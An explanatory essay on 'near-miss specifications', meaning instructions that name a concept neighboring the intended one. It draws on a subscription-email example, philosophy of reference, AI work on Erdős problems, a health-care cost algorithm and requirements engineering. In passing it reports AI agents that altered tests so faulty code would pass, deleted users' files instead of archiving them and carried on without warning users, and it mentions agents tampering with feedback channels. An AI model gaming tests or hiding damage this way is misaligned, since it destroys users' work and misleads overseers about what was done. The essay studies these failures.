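# Near-miss specifications: objectives that name a neighbor of the intended concept

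## Stated target and intended target

A near-miss specification is an instruction, requirement or reward that names a concept close to the one its author had in mind. The wording is clear and the request is sensible, so checking it for vagueness, gaps or contradictions reveals none. An AI system can carry it out perfectly and still do the wrong thing. People have always made this mistake with one another, but it has become more serious with AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and act on a request by sending emails, changing files or spending money, often without checking back.

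The *stated target* is the concept the written specification names. The *intended target* is the concept the specification's author wanted the system to pursue. A *neighbor* of a concept is a different concept close enough to it that someone could name or choose it instead without the substitution looking odd. In a near-miss specification, the stated target is a neighbor of the intended target.

"Near-miss specification" is a description that no field has adopted as a term. "Near miss" has other uses. In machine learning, Patrick Winston used it for an example that narrowly falls outside the concept a program is learning. Brian Tomasik uses it on his site Reducing Suffering for an AI whose values are almost right. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) uses it for tasks that fail on a single checklist item.

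### The October offer

In an invented example, a manager at a subscription company asks an agent to email a discount, meant to win back former customers, to "everyone who cancelled in October". The company consistently uses "cancelled" to mean that a customer switched off automatic renewal. In October, 1,200 customers did that. Each of them keeps the service until their paid period ends, which may be many months away for someone on an annual plan.

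The manager means the customers whose service ended in October. There are 900 of them.

| | Service ended in October | Service did not end in October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off renewal in October | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Did not switch off renewal in October | 300 | not relevant | |
| Total | 900 | | |

An agent that follows the request literally sends 1,200 emails. Half go to people outside the group she means, who learn that the company gives discounts to customers who leave. Of the 900 people she wanted to reach, 300 get no email. Every address is valid, 1,200 is a believable number, and the agent would be correct if it reported that it had written to everyone who cancelled in October.

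How much harm the wrong word does depends partly on the company. If service stopped the moment a customer cancelled, the two groups would be the same people and the wrong word would do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, makes the general point that a difference between the specified goal and the intended one is a consequential defect only if pursuing the specified goal can produce behavior that violates what people required. So the manager could have used the same sentence safely for years, until the company introduced annual plans.

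### Faults that look similar

Ambiguous wording allows more than one reading even for a reader who knows the context. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to schedule an important meeting for "next Friday". Two careful readers can disagree about which Friday that is, and either may notice the problem without help. The word "cancelled" in the October request would also be ambiguous at some companies. The request is a near miss only because staff at this company use the word in one way. The boundary between the two faults will sometimes be a matter of judgment.

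When information is missing, an instruction doesn't fully identify its target. In another example from the same work, a user asks for a money transfer without giving the recipient's bank account, and the agent makes one up. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured this habit in agents that run software infrastructure. The less clearly the instructions identified the target, the more often the agents acted on the wrong one. They inferred a plausible target from their environment and acted without confirming that it was the one the user meant. Vague wording about the intended scope did less damage as long as only one target was possible. This result bears only indirectly on near misses, but it is not reassuring, because a near miss supplies exactly one target and the agent has no missing information to notice.

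A request to send the win-back offer to everyone who *renewed* in October would state a plainly wrong objective, and any colleague would question it. Nobody would question a request to email people who have switched off renewal, because many companies send such emails.

A system can also game a correct objective. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Winning was the right objective, but the program pursued it in the wrong way. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, likewise warn that a capable agent may misbehave even when its objective is correct, for instance by tampering with its feedback channel. The email agent, by contrast, pursues its stated objective without gaming it, but that objective names the wrong group. Changing one phrase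 would fix the problem.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents' errors, includes a more similar case. People who report a software bug often add their own theory of its cause, and agents frequently follow that theory when it is reasonable but mistaken. The target (fix the bug) is right and the supporting belief is wrong, so running the code can expose the error, whereas nothing in the company's customer database contradicts the manager.

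### What words refer to and what speakers refer to

If she had asked a colleague from her own team, the colleague might well have emailed the right 900 people, or checked with her first. Philosophers of language have explained much of how listeners infer what a speaker means.

Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) distinguishes two uses of a phrase such as "the man drinking a martini." Suppose someone at a party sees an interesting-looking man with a martini glass and asks who the man drinking a martini is. Even if the glass holds water, the question is about that man, and a guest who knows him can answer it. In this use, which Donnellan called *referential*, the description is a tool for getting the listener to pick somebody out, and another description would have served as well. Now suppose the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking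 a martini at the union's annual party, and asks the same question with nobody particular in mind. This use is *attributive*. He is asking about whoever fits the description, so if no one is drinking a martini, his question is about no one.

Orders work the same way. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" when the only book is beside the table. The listener can bring that book and ask whether it is "the book you meant", and it may be. But if the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prize antique table, where nothing should be put, only a book on that table would satisfy the order.

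Saul Kripke introduced the terms still in use in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The *semantic referent* is what the words pick out in the language. The *speaker's referent* is, roughly, the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words pick out. In his example, two men see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but in another sense both men are talking about Smith. According to the university notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, Kripke distinguished such gaps between speaker's meaning and word meaning from simple ambiguity. Unlike "bank", which has two meanings in English, "Jones" does not gain a second meaning when two people mistake someone else for him.

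A listener can often recover the speaker's referent because speakers normally choose descriptions that they believe fit. The listener can look for something the speaker could have taken to fit the words, but this takes evidence. *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (Smit, 2018) identifies what that evidence supports as the *public referent*, the object that the cues available to everyone at the time indicate the speaker means. At the party, these cues are the glass and the direction of the speaker's gaze, which would not be available over the telephone.

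AI researchers took up the distinction early. Kronfeld (1988) analyzed it as a first step toward a model of referring in *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*. But less of it applies to the win-back request than one might hope.

If there is no book on the table, nothing matches the order, and the listener can tell that something is wrong. "Cancelled in October" matches 1,200 people, so there is no such warning. Kripke's case is the better parallel because Jones is a real person, and the two men who mistake someone else for him notice nothing wrong.

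The manager means whoever lost service in October and does not have 900 particular people in mind, so her use of the description is attributive. Donnellan held that attributive descriptions do not leave the same room for misdescription, because there is no particular thing to misdescribe. Strictly, then, her mistake is not a case of his referential use. She has a concept and the wrong word for it, so the broader idea of speaker's meaning fits her better than speaker's reference does. This matters in practice because an agent has no object, like the book, to hold up and ask about. If it showed her 1,200 names, she would probably recognize few of them, and she would need to see how it had chosen them. If she had been looking at a list of 900 names and called them "everyone who cancelled", the list would have shown whom she meant.

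Software is good at finding the semantic referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions extends to plurals through the universal claim that everything that is F is G. A database query used to email every customer with an October cancellation date has the same form.

Other cues point to the 900. A "win-back offer" is meant for people who have left, and a colleague may remember who received last month's. A language model can pick up the first cue and, if it has access to old campaigns, the second. But it also has a database column that matches the manager's word exactly, which is a strong cue for the 1,200. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes judging agents by what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean. The standard is attractive, but it gives no single answer here, because a reasonable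 newcomer would take "cancelled" literally and a reasonable teammate might not.

Unlike the party guest, an agent that correctly guesses the intended group must still choose how to specify it. Donnellan discusses a speaker who says that the "United States Chamber of Deputies" contains representatives of two major parties. P. F. Strawson had suggested that listeners quietly amend such a statement and then judge the amended version. Donnellan replied that there is no single amended version, because several descriptions would pick out what the speaker meant, and he might reject the correct title if he heard it. This hardly matters in conversation, but an agent must run one particular filter, and "service ended", "subscription expired" and "account closed" may each return different customers.

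Mistakes are also easier to correct in conversation. The guest who names the wrong man loses a few seconds, but 1,200 emails can't be called back. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that people start to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and other work in which people did so less often when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent.

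### Where the neighbor gets in

The wrong concept can enter at three points. The manager may pick the wrong term. She may write "service ended", but an assistant may shorten it to "October cancellations" when turning her note into a work ticket. Or the agent may receive her exact words and still filter on the cancellation date.

| Where the neighbor enters | What the manager writes | What the agent receives | Is the specification defective? |
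|---|---|---|---|
| Author's choice of term | "cancelled" | "cancelled" | Yes |
| Copying or translation | "service ended" | "cancelled" | Yes |
| Agent's reading | "service ended" | "service ended" | No |

The same 1,200 people get the email in every row, so the outcome alone cannot show where the error is. Finding it requires comparing the texts and sometimes asking the manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also calls for tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective. If the agent misreads a correct term, the specification is sound and is not a near miss. Schneier and Raghavan classify it as ordinary failure when a user asks for third-quarter numbers and gets the second quarter's. If the user had typed the wrong quarter, an agent that delivered those numbers would have followed the instruction.

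Abbaschian gives some support for separating these points. He synthesizes existing literature from nine fields, identifies eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding, and places each at a particular point in the process, such as the speaker's formulation or the listener's inference. For the formulation stage, the mechanism he draws from communication theory is ambiguity, in which the wording permits a second reading, rather than a speaker clearly naming the wrong thing.

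Authors pick wrong terms either by a slip or because they believe the term is right, and rereading helps only with slips. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email, which was an attack on the account of the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", but by his own account he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik, who retells the story on Reducing Suffering, remarks that a gibberish reply would have done no harm. Delavan could have caught his slip by rereading, but the manager believes that "cancelled" is the right word, so she would approve her request however often she reread it.

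AI safety researchers draw the same distinction at a larger scale. Kenton and colleagues use two terms from Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The *ideal specification* describes the system the designer had in mind, and the *design specification* is what the designer actually builds into it. Misspecification is the gap between them. Rudner and Toner also use a third level, the *revealed specification*, which is how the system behaves once it is running. They imagine a robot that should move a mug promptly without breaking anything. Its designer may write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. The robot's movements then show how well the formula matched what the designer wanted. A wrong term or a faulty copy makes the design specification differ from the ideal one, and the robot's behavior differs from the design specification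 when the agent misreads it.

Most gaps between ideal and design are not near misses. The mug formula is a rough stand-in, and its designer knows it. Amazon's résumé-screening tool is closer to a near miss. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but trained the tool on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it learned to favor candidates who resembled them. Favoring strong candidates and favoring candidates who resemble past hires would both look reasonable in a project plan. After several months, engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

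Even if the design matched the ideal, the agent could still misinterpret it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that under realistic conditions, training errors guarantee some departure from the intended objective, however good the specification. For example, the agent may still use the wrong column after the manager replaces "cancelled" with "service ended".

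## Documented cases and what they cost

Real near misses are harder to find than invented ones because the work looks finished and usually nobody has a second result to compare it with. The best-documented examples come from mathematics, where experts can establish that an answer is correct and then separately ask whether it answers the intended question.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved problems scattered through his papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 of them as solved.

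From 2 to 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checks them with a verifier that also works in prose. The verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded these answers (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). They set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a definite verdict on the other 200.

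| Verdict | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50, or almost four in five, answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Those 50 are about 7% of all 700 problems. Misstated problems are overrepresented among the correct answers because a mistaken version of a hard problem is often easier than the real one, so Aletheia was more likely to solve it.

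Eight of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues counted the other five as apparently new, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number at four. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* based on their difficulty and interest. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of them over repeated attempts, including one that Erdős made in 1931, at the age of 18. The 137 flawed proofs are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The other 50 answers remain more relevant, because better proofs do not fix a misstated problem.

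### Where the fifty answers went wrong

Feng and colleagues do not break the 50 down by cause, but they say most came from confused conventions. Mathematicians use some terms in more than one established sense, and Aletheia often picked the wrong one.

One example of an ambiguous term is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences. The sixth term of an additive convolution is found by multiplying pairs of terms whose positions add up to 6, such as the second and the fourth, and summing the results. A Dirichlet convolution instead uses pairs whose positions multiply to 6, such as the second and the third. Another example is "complete". In one common usage, a set of whole numbers is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct members of the set, and strongly complete if this remains true after any finite number of members are removed. The powers of two (1, 2,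 4, 8 and so on) are complete but not strongly complete, because without the 1 they produce only even sums. A correct proof about one kind of completeness can leave the question about the other open.

Bloom's website explains its conventions, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations. Feng and colleagues call this ambiguity, although a reader who knew the website would have seen only one meaning. Most of these errors therefore entered when the agent read the problems, the last of the three points of entry. One could also place them at the copying stage, since the problems reached Aletheia without their definitions.

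A smaller number of the problems really were misstated. Some had lost a condition or picked up an error when they were copied to the website. In others, Erdős himself had left out a condition.

Erdős-75 belongs to the last group. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by links. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colors needed to color its points so that linked points always differ. An *independent set* is a set of points with no links among them. The problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite parts are easy to color. Here "easy to color" means that, for every positive ε and all large enough n, each part with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

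Aletheia showed that such a graph exists, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another internal model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. The corrected form of that stronger question requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The model's proof builds a graph with 2^ℵ₁ points, a larger infinity, so it works only because that condition was missing.

The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 survey by Erdős, but the survey misstated it. Erdős had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper, so the error in the survey was a slip. Unlike the manager's mistaken belief about "cancelled", it could be caught by comparing documents.

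A machine-checked proof would not have revealed the omission. In Lean, a language for such proofs, someone first writes the problem as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof leads to that statement. If the survey omits the limit on the number of points, a faithful formal version omits it too, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof that uses a larger graph. Formalizing a problem also adds another copying step, where someone can mistakenly write a neighboring problem instead of the intended one.

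Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with misread or misstated problems. That is true of the check itself, but writing the formal statement can help. Lean requires the writer to choose between the two kinds of convolution, and a person can then review that choice.

### Erdős-728

Erdős-728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by an AI system working autonomously, but the first proof settled the wrong version of the problem. The problem is to find how far a+b can exceed n when a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)! exactly, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

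Without further limits the answer is trivial. If b equals n, then a!·b! and n!·(a+b−n)! are equal, so the first divides the second, and a+b exceeds n by a, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably wanted something harder. In 1968 he had shown that if a!·b! divides n! alone, a+b can exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n. The natural next question is what the extra factor (a+b−n)! makes possible at that scale.

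*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had translated it into Lean. Participants in an online forum objected that the problem's published wording left Erdős's intention unclear. They worked out which version he had probably meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result.

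The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version. On 6 January Aristotle produced the proof, which shows that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂ and any positive ε below one half, infinitely many solutions have a and b both between εn and (1−ε)n and a+b greater than n by between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. By 11 January AI systems had solved two related problems, which turned out to need only modifications of the same argument.

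The mistake wasted two days. Erdős died in 1996 and could not be consulted, but people on the forum knew the subject well enough to say what the problem should have been, and Barreto could run the systems again.

Accounts of the original defect differ. Sothanaphan describes the wording as vague, which would make the problem statement ambiguous rather than a near miss. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the original formulation allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions, which suggests that it clearly stated the wrong problem.

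### How curators check problem statements

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) takes the second view and lists Erdős-728 as a mathematical error in the source. The paper describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems, which Google DeepMind maintains with many outside contributors. Because AI systems now work on large numbers of these statements, the collection's curators put a lot of effort into checking that each one matches what its author meant.

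Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution. Contributors support new definitions with small test statements, which should be easy to prove if the definition is right. AI tools compare the formal statements with the original text and flag differences for a person to examine. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove everything in the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misstated problems, since an open problem that becomes easy is often missing a condition. The maintainers pass corrections back to the original sources, including Bloom's website.

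The curators had fixed 291 misstatements by the time of the paper.

| Where the error arose | Typical fault | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | The original is right, but the formal version has a wrong quantifier or a missing condition | 252 |
| Underspecified original | The original relies on a convention that it does not state | 23 |
| Source | The original is not what its author intended | 16 |

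Even a very small translation fault can turn a formula that is sensible on paper into a claim about something else. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Of the 16 source errors, 15 arose when a problem changed as authors copied it from one paper to another. Erdős-918, for example, asks about a graph whose smaller parts have chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀, the size of the set of counting numbers. Erdős and Hajnal wrote it that way in 1968, but a paper by Erdős a year later dropped "at most", and the altered question has trivial solutions. The remaining source error was in Erdős-728.

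These counts probably understate the share of source errors. A Lean expert can find a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with its source, but needs to know the subject to recognize that both state the wrong problem.

*Formal Conjectures* also gives one error rate. An audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those not marked as open research problems, found 14 that did not match their originals, a number the paper gives as a minimum. Seven differed slightly but were still at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a system credit for proving less than intended. There is no matching figure for open problems, where mistakes are harder to spot because nobody has a proof to compare the statement with.

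Adamczewski and Bloom rely more on a single expert. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed all 18 statements that the project had formalized by machine. The other 50 came from *Formal Conjectures*. A checking program rejects any submission that proves a different statement from the official one. This stops an AI system from substituting a neighbor, but does not help if the official statement is itself a neighbor of the intended one.

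Adamczewski and Bloom also reviewed an earlier run in which an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, and by their count the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the ambiguous cases is Erdős-741, part of which asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that the set contains. Even if that share never settles on one value, the set has an upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density is still open.

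Other collections get less scrutiny. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, reused 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI system had translated into Lean. A person had reviewed the 44 that an earlier system resolved and found no misstatements. This is encouraging because misstated conjectures tend to be easier to resolve. Adamczewski did not check the rest and thinks it likely that some are misstated. The best model in the full test resolved 147 conjectures, so the review did not cover at least 103 of them.

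### Cost in place of need

In mathematics, a near-miss specification mostly wastes experts' time. A widely used American health-care algorithm that targeted a neighbor of the intended concept affected who received medical help.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many choose the patients using commercial software that assigns each person a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such product at a large academic hospital. The software used past insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the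 program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sick people generally use more care, but people who have trouble getting care also cost less. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients, so the score ranked them as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8).

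The researchers then simulated a selection in which equally sick patients had equal chances. In the simulation, the Black share of the patients the hospital identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is an estimate of who would have qualified, and the study did not measure how much missing the program harmed anyone's health.

Changing the target made a large difference even with the same data. When the researchers trained their own model to predict total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When they trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. They also worked with the product's manufacturer, which confirmed the original finding in national data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A new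 target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This example is less clear-cut than Erdős-75 because the programs were partly meant to save money, and some of the people who built or bought the software may have wanted to know about cost. For them the specification was sound. It became a near miss when a hospital used the score to decide who needed help. In that use, the error was in the choice of target, before any data reached the model.

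Obermeyer and other colleagues later turned the lesson into a procedure in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which calls the fault "label choice bias" and tells organizations to write down both what an algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) studied how much the choice of target matters when several are reasonable. On a health-care dataset, they found that switching targets could change who was selected more than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target.

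### Agents that damage files

Neither case involved an agent acting on a user's instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of reports about such agents. It analyzes 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to people's files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from bug trackers, forums and social media. They cover confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

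In 76 of the reports, the researchers judged that the agent had pursued the wrong goal. One user wanted a folder reorganized, with the files that fitted no category moved to an archive. The agent deleted those files instead, and the user lost years of teaching materials. Archiving and deleting are neighboring concepts because both clear files out of the way, but only archiving lets the owner get them back. Another agent deleted a directory it should have renamed, and the user lost a full day's work.

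In these examples, however, the users named the right action. The agent made the error when it read or carried out the request, so the specification was not a near miss. The 76 also include agents that altered tests so that faulty code would pass, which is closer to gaming an objective than to mistaking one concept for another. Zhong and colleagues left out every report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so the collection would probably exclude a case where someone typed "delete" but meant "archive".

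The figure of 76 only roughly indicates the size of the problem, because it includes many cases that are not near misses and excludes many of the failures that would come from an author choosing the wrong word. It also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well over the same period.

The collection is more useful for judging how much harm such errors do. Among cases of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack where the researchers could tell whether users recovered, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures cover damage from every cause, including faulty commands and deliberate attacks.

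### How the errors came to light

The Google DeepMind team did not learn how few of Aletheia's answers mattered until its last round of review, when it checked whether each solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues describe this review as the longest and hardest part of the project. The number of meaningful answers fell substantially during the review, and again when the team showed the solutions privately to outside experts. After consulting such experts, the team learned that Erdős-75 was not the intended problem.

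An unexpectedly easy solution is often the first clue that a problem has been misstated. Erdős stated Erdős-124 in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. The flaw became apparent when an AI system found a solution that followed almost immediately from a known result. For Erdős-918, commenters on the website and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof both found trivial answers. There was no such clue for Erdős-75, because the misstated version was a substantial problem in its own right.

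Checking the health-care algorithm against its stated target, cost, would also have revealed no error, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the health of patients with the same score, using diagnoses and laboratory results that the hospital already had.

Owners usually discover damaged files by looking at them. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% had not noticed, and security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed losses is probably higher, because undiscovered losses go unreported. Users could not rely on the agents to warn them, since the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases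 where their reaction is known.

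## Classifying the defect with requirements engineering

Very different checks exposed those errors. Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a system must do before anyone builds it, sort defects into classes so that a reviewer knows which check to run. A script can find a missing value and a second reader may catch an ambiguous phrase, but finding a wrong objective usually takes someone who knows what the author wanted.

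Sorting defects matters because no project has the time and money to run every check on every requirement. Hayes, Holbrook and colleagues (2006) start from this constraint in *A case history of international space station requirement faults*. They used a list of fault types to look for trends in the station's requirements and decide where checking would reduce risk.

### The eight attributes of IEEE 830

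The *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications* (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers [IEEE], 1998), usually called IEEE 830, lists eight attributes of a good specification. A defect is classified by the attribute it violates. The manager's request to email "everyone who cancelled in October" does well on nearly all eight attributes.

| Attribute | What it requires | The October request |
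|---|---|---|
| Correct | The software really must meet every stated requirement | Fails |
| Unambiguous | Each requirement has only one interpretation | Passes, because the company uses "cancelled" in one way |
| Complete | All significant requirements, responses to inputs and definitions are present | Passes, with no visible gap |
| Consistent | No requirements in the document conflict | Passes |
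| Ranked | Each requirement carries a mark of its importance or stability | Hardly matters for a single request |
| Verifiable | An affordable process can show whether the product meets the requirement | Passes, because anyone can compare the emails with the database |
| Modifiable | The structure makes changes easy | Passes, because changing one phrase is enough |
| Traceable | The origin of each requirement is clear | Passes, because it came from the manager |

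On a strict reading, the request is arguably not "complete" either, because it omits the requirement the manager wanted, an email to everyone whose service ended. But a reviewer could notice the omission only by knowing what she wanted, and they would need the same knowledge to check for correctness.

Verifiability can make a near miss harder to catch. IEEE's example of a verifiable requirement is that a program must produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds every time. A tester with a stopwatch can confirm that the program meets this requirement without learning whether the customer cares about a different event. The email agent's report of 1,200 messages sent has the same limitation.

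According to IEEE, there is "no tool or procedure that ensures correctness", but two partial checks are available. Reviewers can compare the specification with a higher-level specification, other project documents and applicable standards, or the customer or user can judge whether it reflects their actual needs. A conflict with a higher-level document counts as incorrectness, because IEEE uses "consistent" only to describe the absence of conflicts within the specification.

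The first check would have caught the slip in Erdős-75, and it would catch the October request if there were a campaign plan that referred to customers whose service had ended. If the request started with the manager, tracing it to its origin leads back to her and the same wrong word. The second check is weak because she would approve her own sentence. IEEE's advice on prototypes is more promising, because customers are more likely to react to a prototype than to a written specification, and a prototype shows them behavior they did not anticipate. A preview of the campaign that included an annual subscriber with eight months left might do the same for her.

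The successor to IEEE 830 is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which is still current after a review that ended in April 2025. It distinguishes *requirements verification*, which confirms that requirements are well formed, from *requirements validation*, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. A near miss passes verification but fails validation, so a team that only verifies its requirements has no reason to suspect a problem.

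The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) makes the same distinction. Its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) describes verification as checking whether the requirements are "defined correctly" and validation as checking whether the team is "building the right thing". It defines a correct requirement as an accurate representation of the need or source behind it, and it lists "unambiguous" and "verifiable" as separate characteristics. Most of the guide's 42 rules concern form, such as avoiding vague words, defining terms and stating units, and a requirement can follow all 42 and still name a neighbor of the intended concept.

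The INCOSE rule to leave phrases about purpose out of the requirement statement could make matters worse. It keeps the statement focused on the obligation, but it would also remove "win-back offer", the main clue that the manager meant people who had left. The guide does allow each requirement to have attributes, which are extra information that helps people understand it. An author who follows the rule should therefore record the purpose in an attribute, and whoever gives the requirement to an agent should include the attributes.

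### 588 defects at Bosch

In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski applied the IEEE classes to a Bosch project in which about 50 people developed a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car over four and a half years. They classified all 588 defects that the team had reported in the system requirements, which numbered around 2,000 by the end. Reviews of the requirements caught 509 of the defects, and the other 79 were found later. The hours in the table come only from those 79 and include the time spent repairing the consequences.

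| Class | Defects | Share | Found after review | Average hours to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 35% | 30 | 12 |
| Incomplete | 154 | 26% | 19 | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 75 | 13% | 3 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 8% | 7 | 11 |
| Not traceable | 45 | 8% | 10 | 4 |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 5% | 9 | 29 |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 5% | 0 | no data |
| Not ranked | 1 | under 1% | 1 | 3 |

Incorrect requirements were the most common defect and outnumbered ambiguous ones by more than four to one. Fixing an inconsistent requirement took more than twice as long, although that average rests on nine defects, one of which took 86 hours. Reviewers had missed that one because it involved 16 requirements in different documents. When a defect was found affected the repair time at least as much as its class did. Defects that engineers found during later requirements work or in a design review took three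 to five hours to fix on average, while those found during vehicle testing took 23.

Several of the incorrect requirements look like near misses. One described what should happen after a request to raise the target voltage, and it said that the power control unit should reach a certain voltage. The unit is the converter itself, and the author meant its output voltage. Langenfeld and colleagues call this kind of defect cosmetic, because readers give the requirement its intended meaning rather than its actual one. The record supports them, since reviews caught all 85 wording defects and none turned up later. But the engineers had a clue that readers of "cancelled in October" lack, because they know that a device does not reach a voltage and so the sentence sounds slightly odd to them.

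A second requirement limited overshoot, the brief surge that follows a jump in voltage. The original version set the limit at a certain parameter, and the corrected version changed it to the target voltage plus that parameter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 48 volts and the parameter is 5 volts. The correction then raises the limit from 5 volts to 53. The original reads naturally because engineers often use "overshoot" to mean the amount above the target, but in the corrected formula it means the peak voltage, a neighboring quantity that needs a different limit.

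In seven other cases, engineers needed a number before the hardware data existed, so they entered a plausible value to run a test and then forgot to replace it. In another 18 cases, they assigned no value. A program can easily list parameters with no value, but a forgotten placeholder looks like any other number in the database. The placeholder was also adequate for the original test, much as the manager's sentence was harmless until her company introduced annual plans.

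Some defects classed as "incomplete" are also near misses. One of the team's requirements, for a cooling fan, applied only to versions of the converter with a fan, but the author had not marked the restriction. Langenfeld and colleagues found 34 defects in which an author had forgotten a special case like this, and they classed them all as incomplete. But a requirement that covers every version when the author meant only some also names a neighboring group. The missing condition in Erdős-75 had the same effect.

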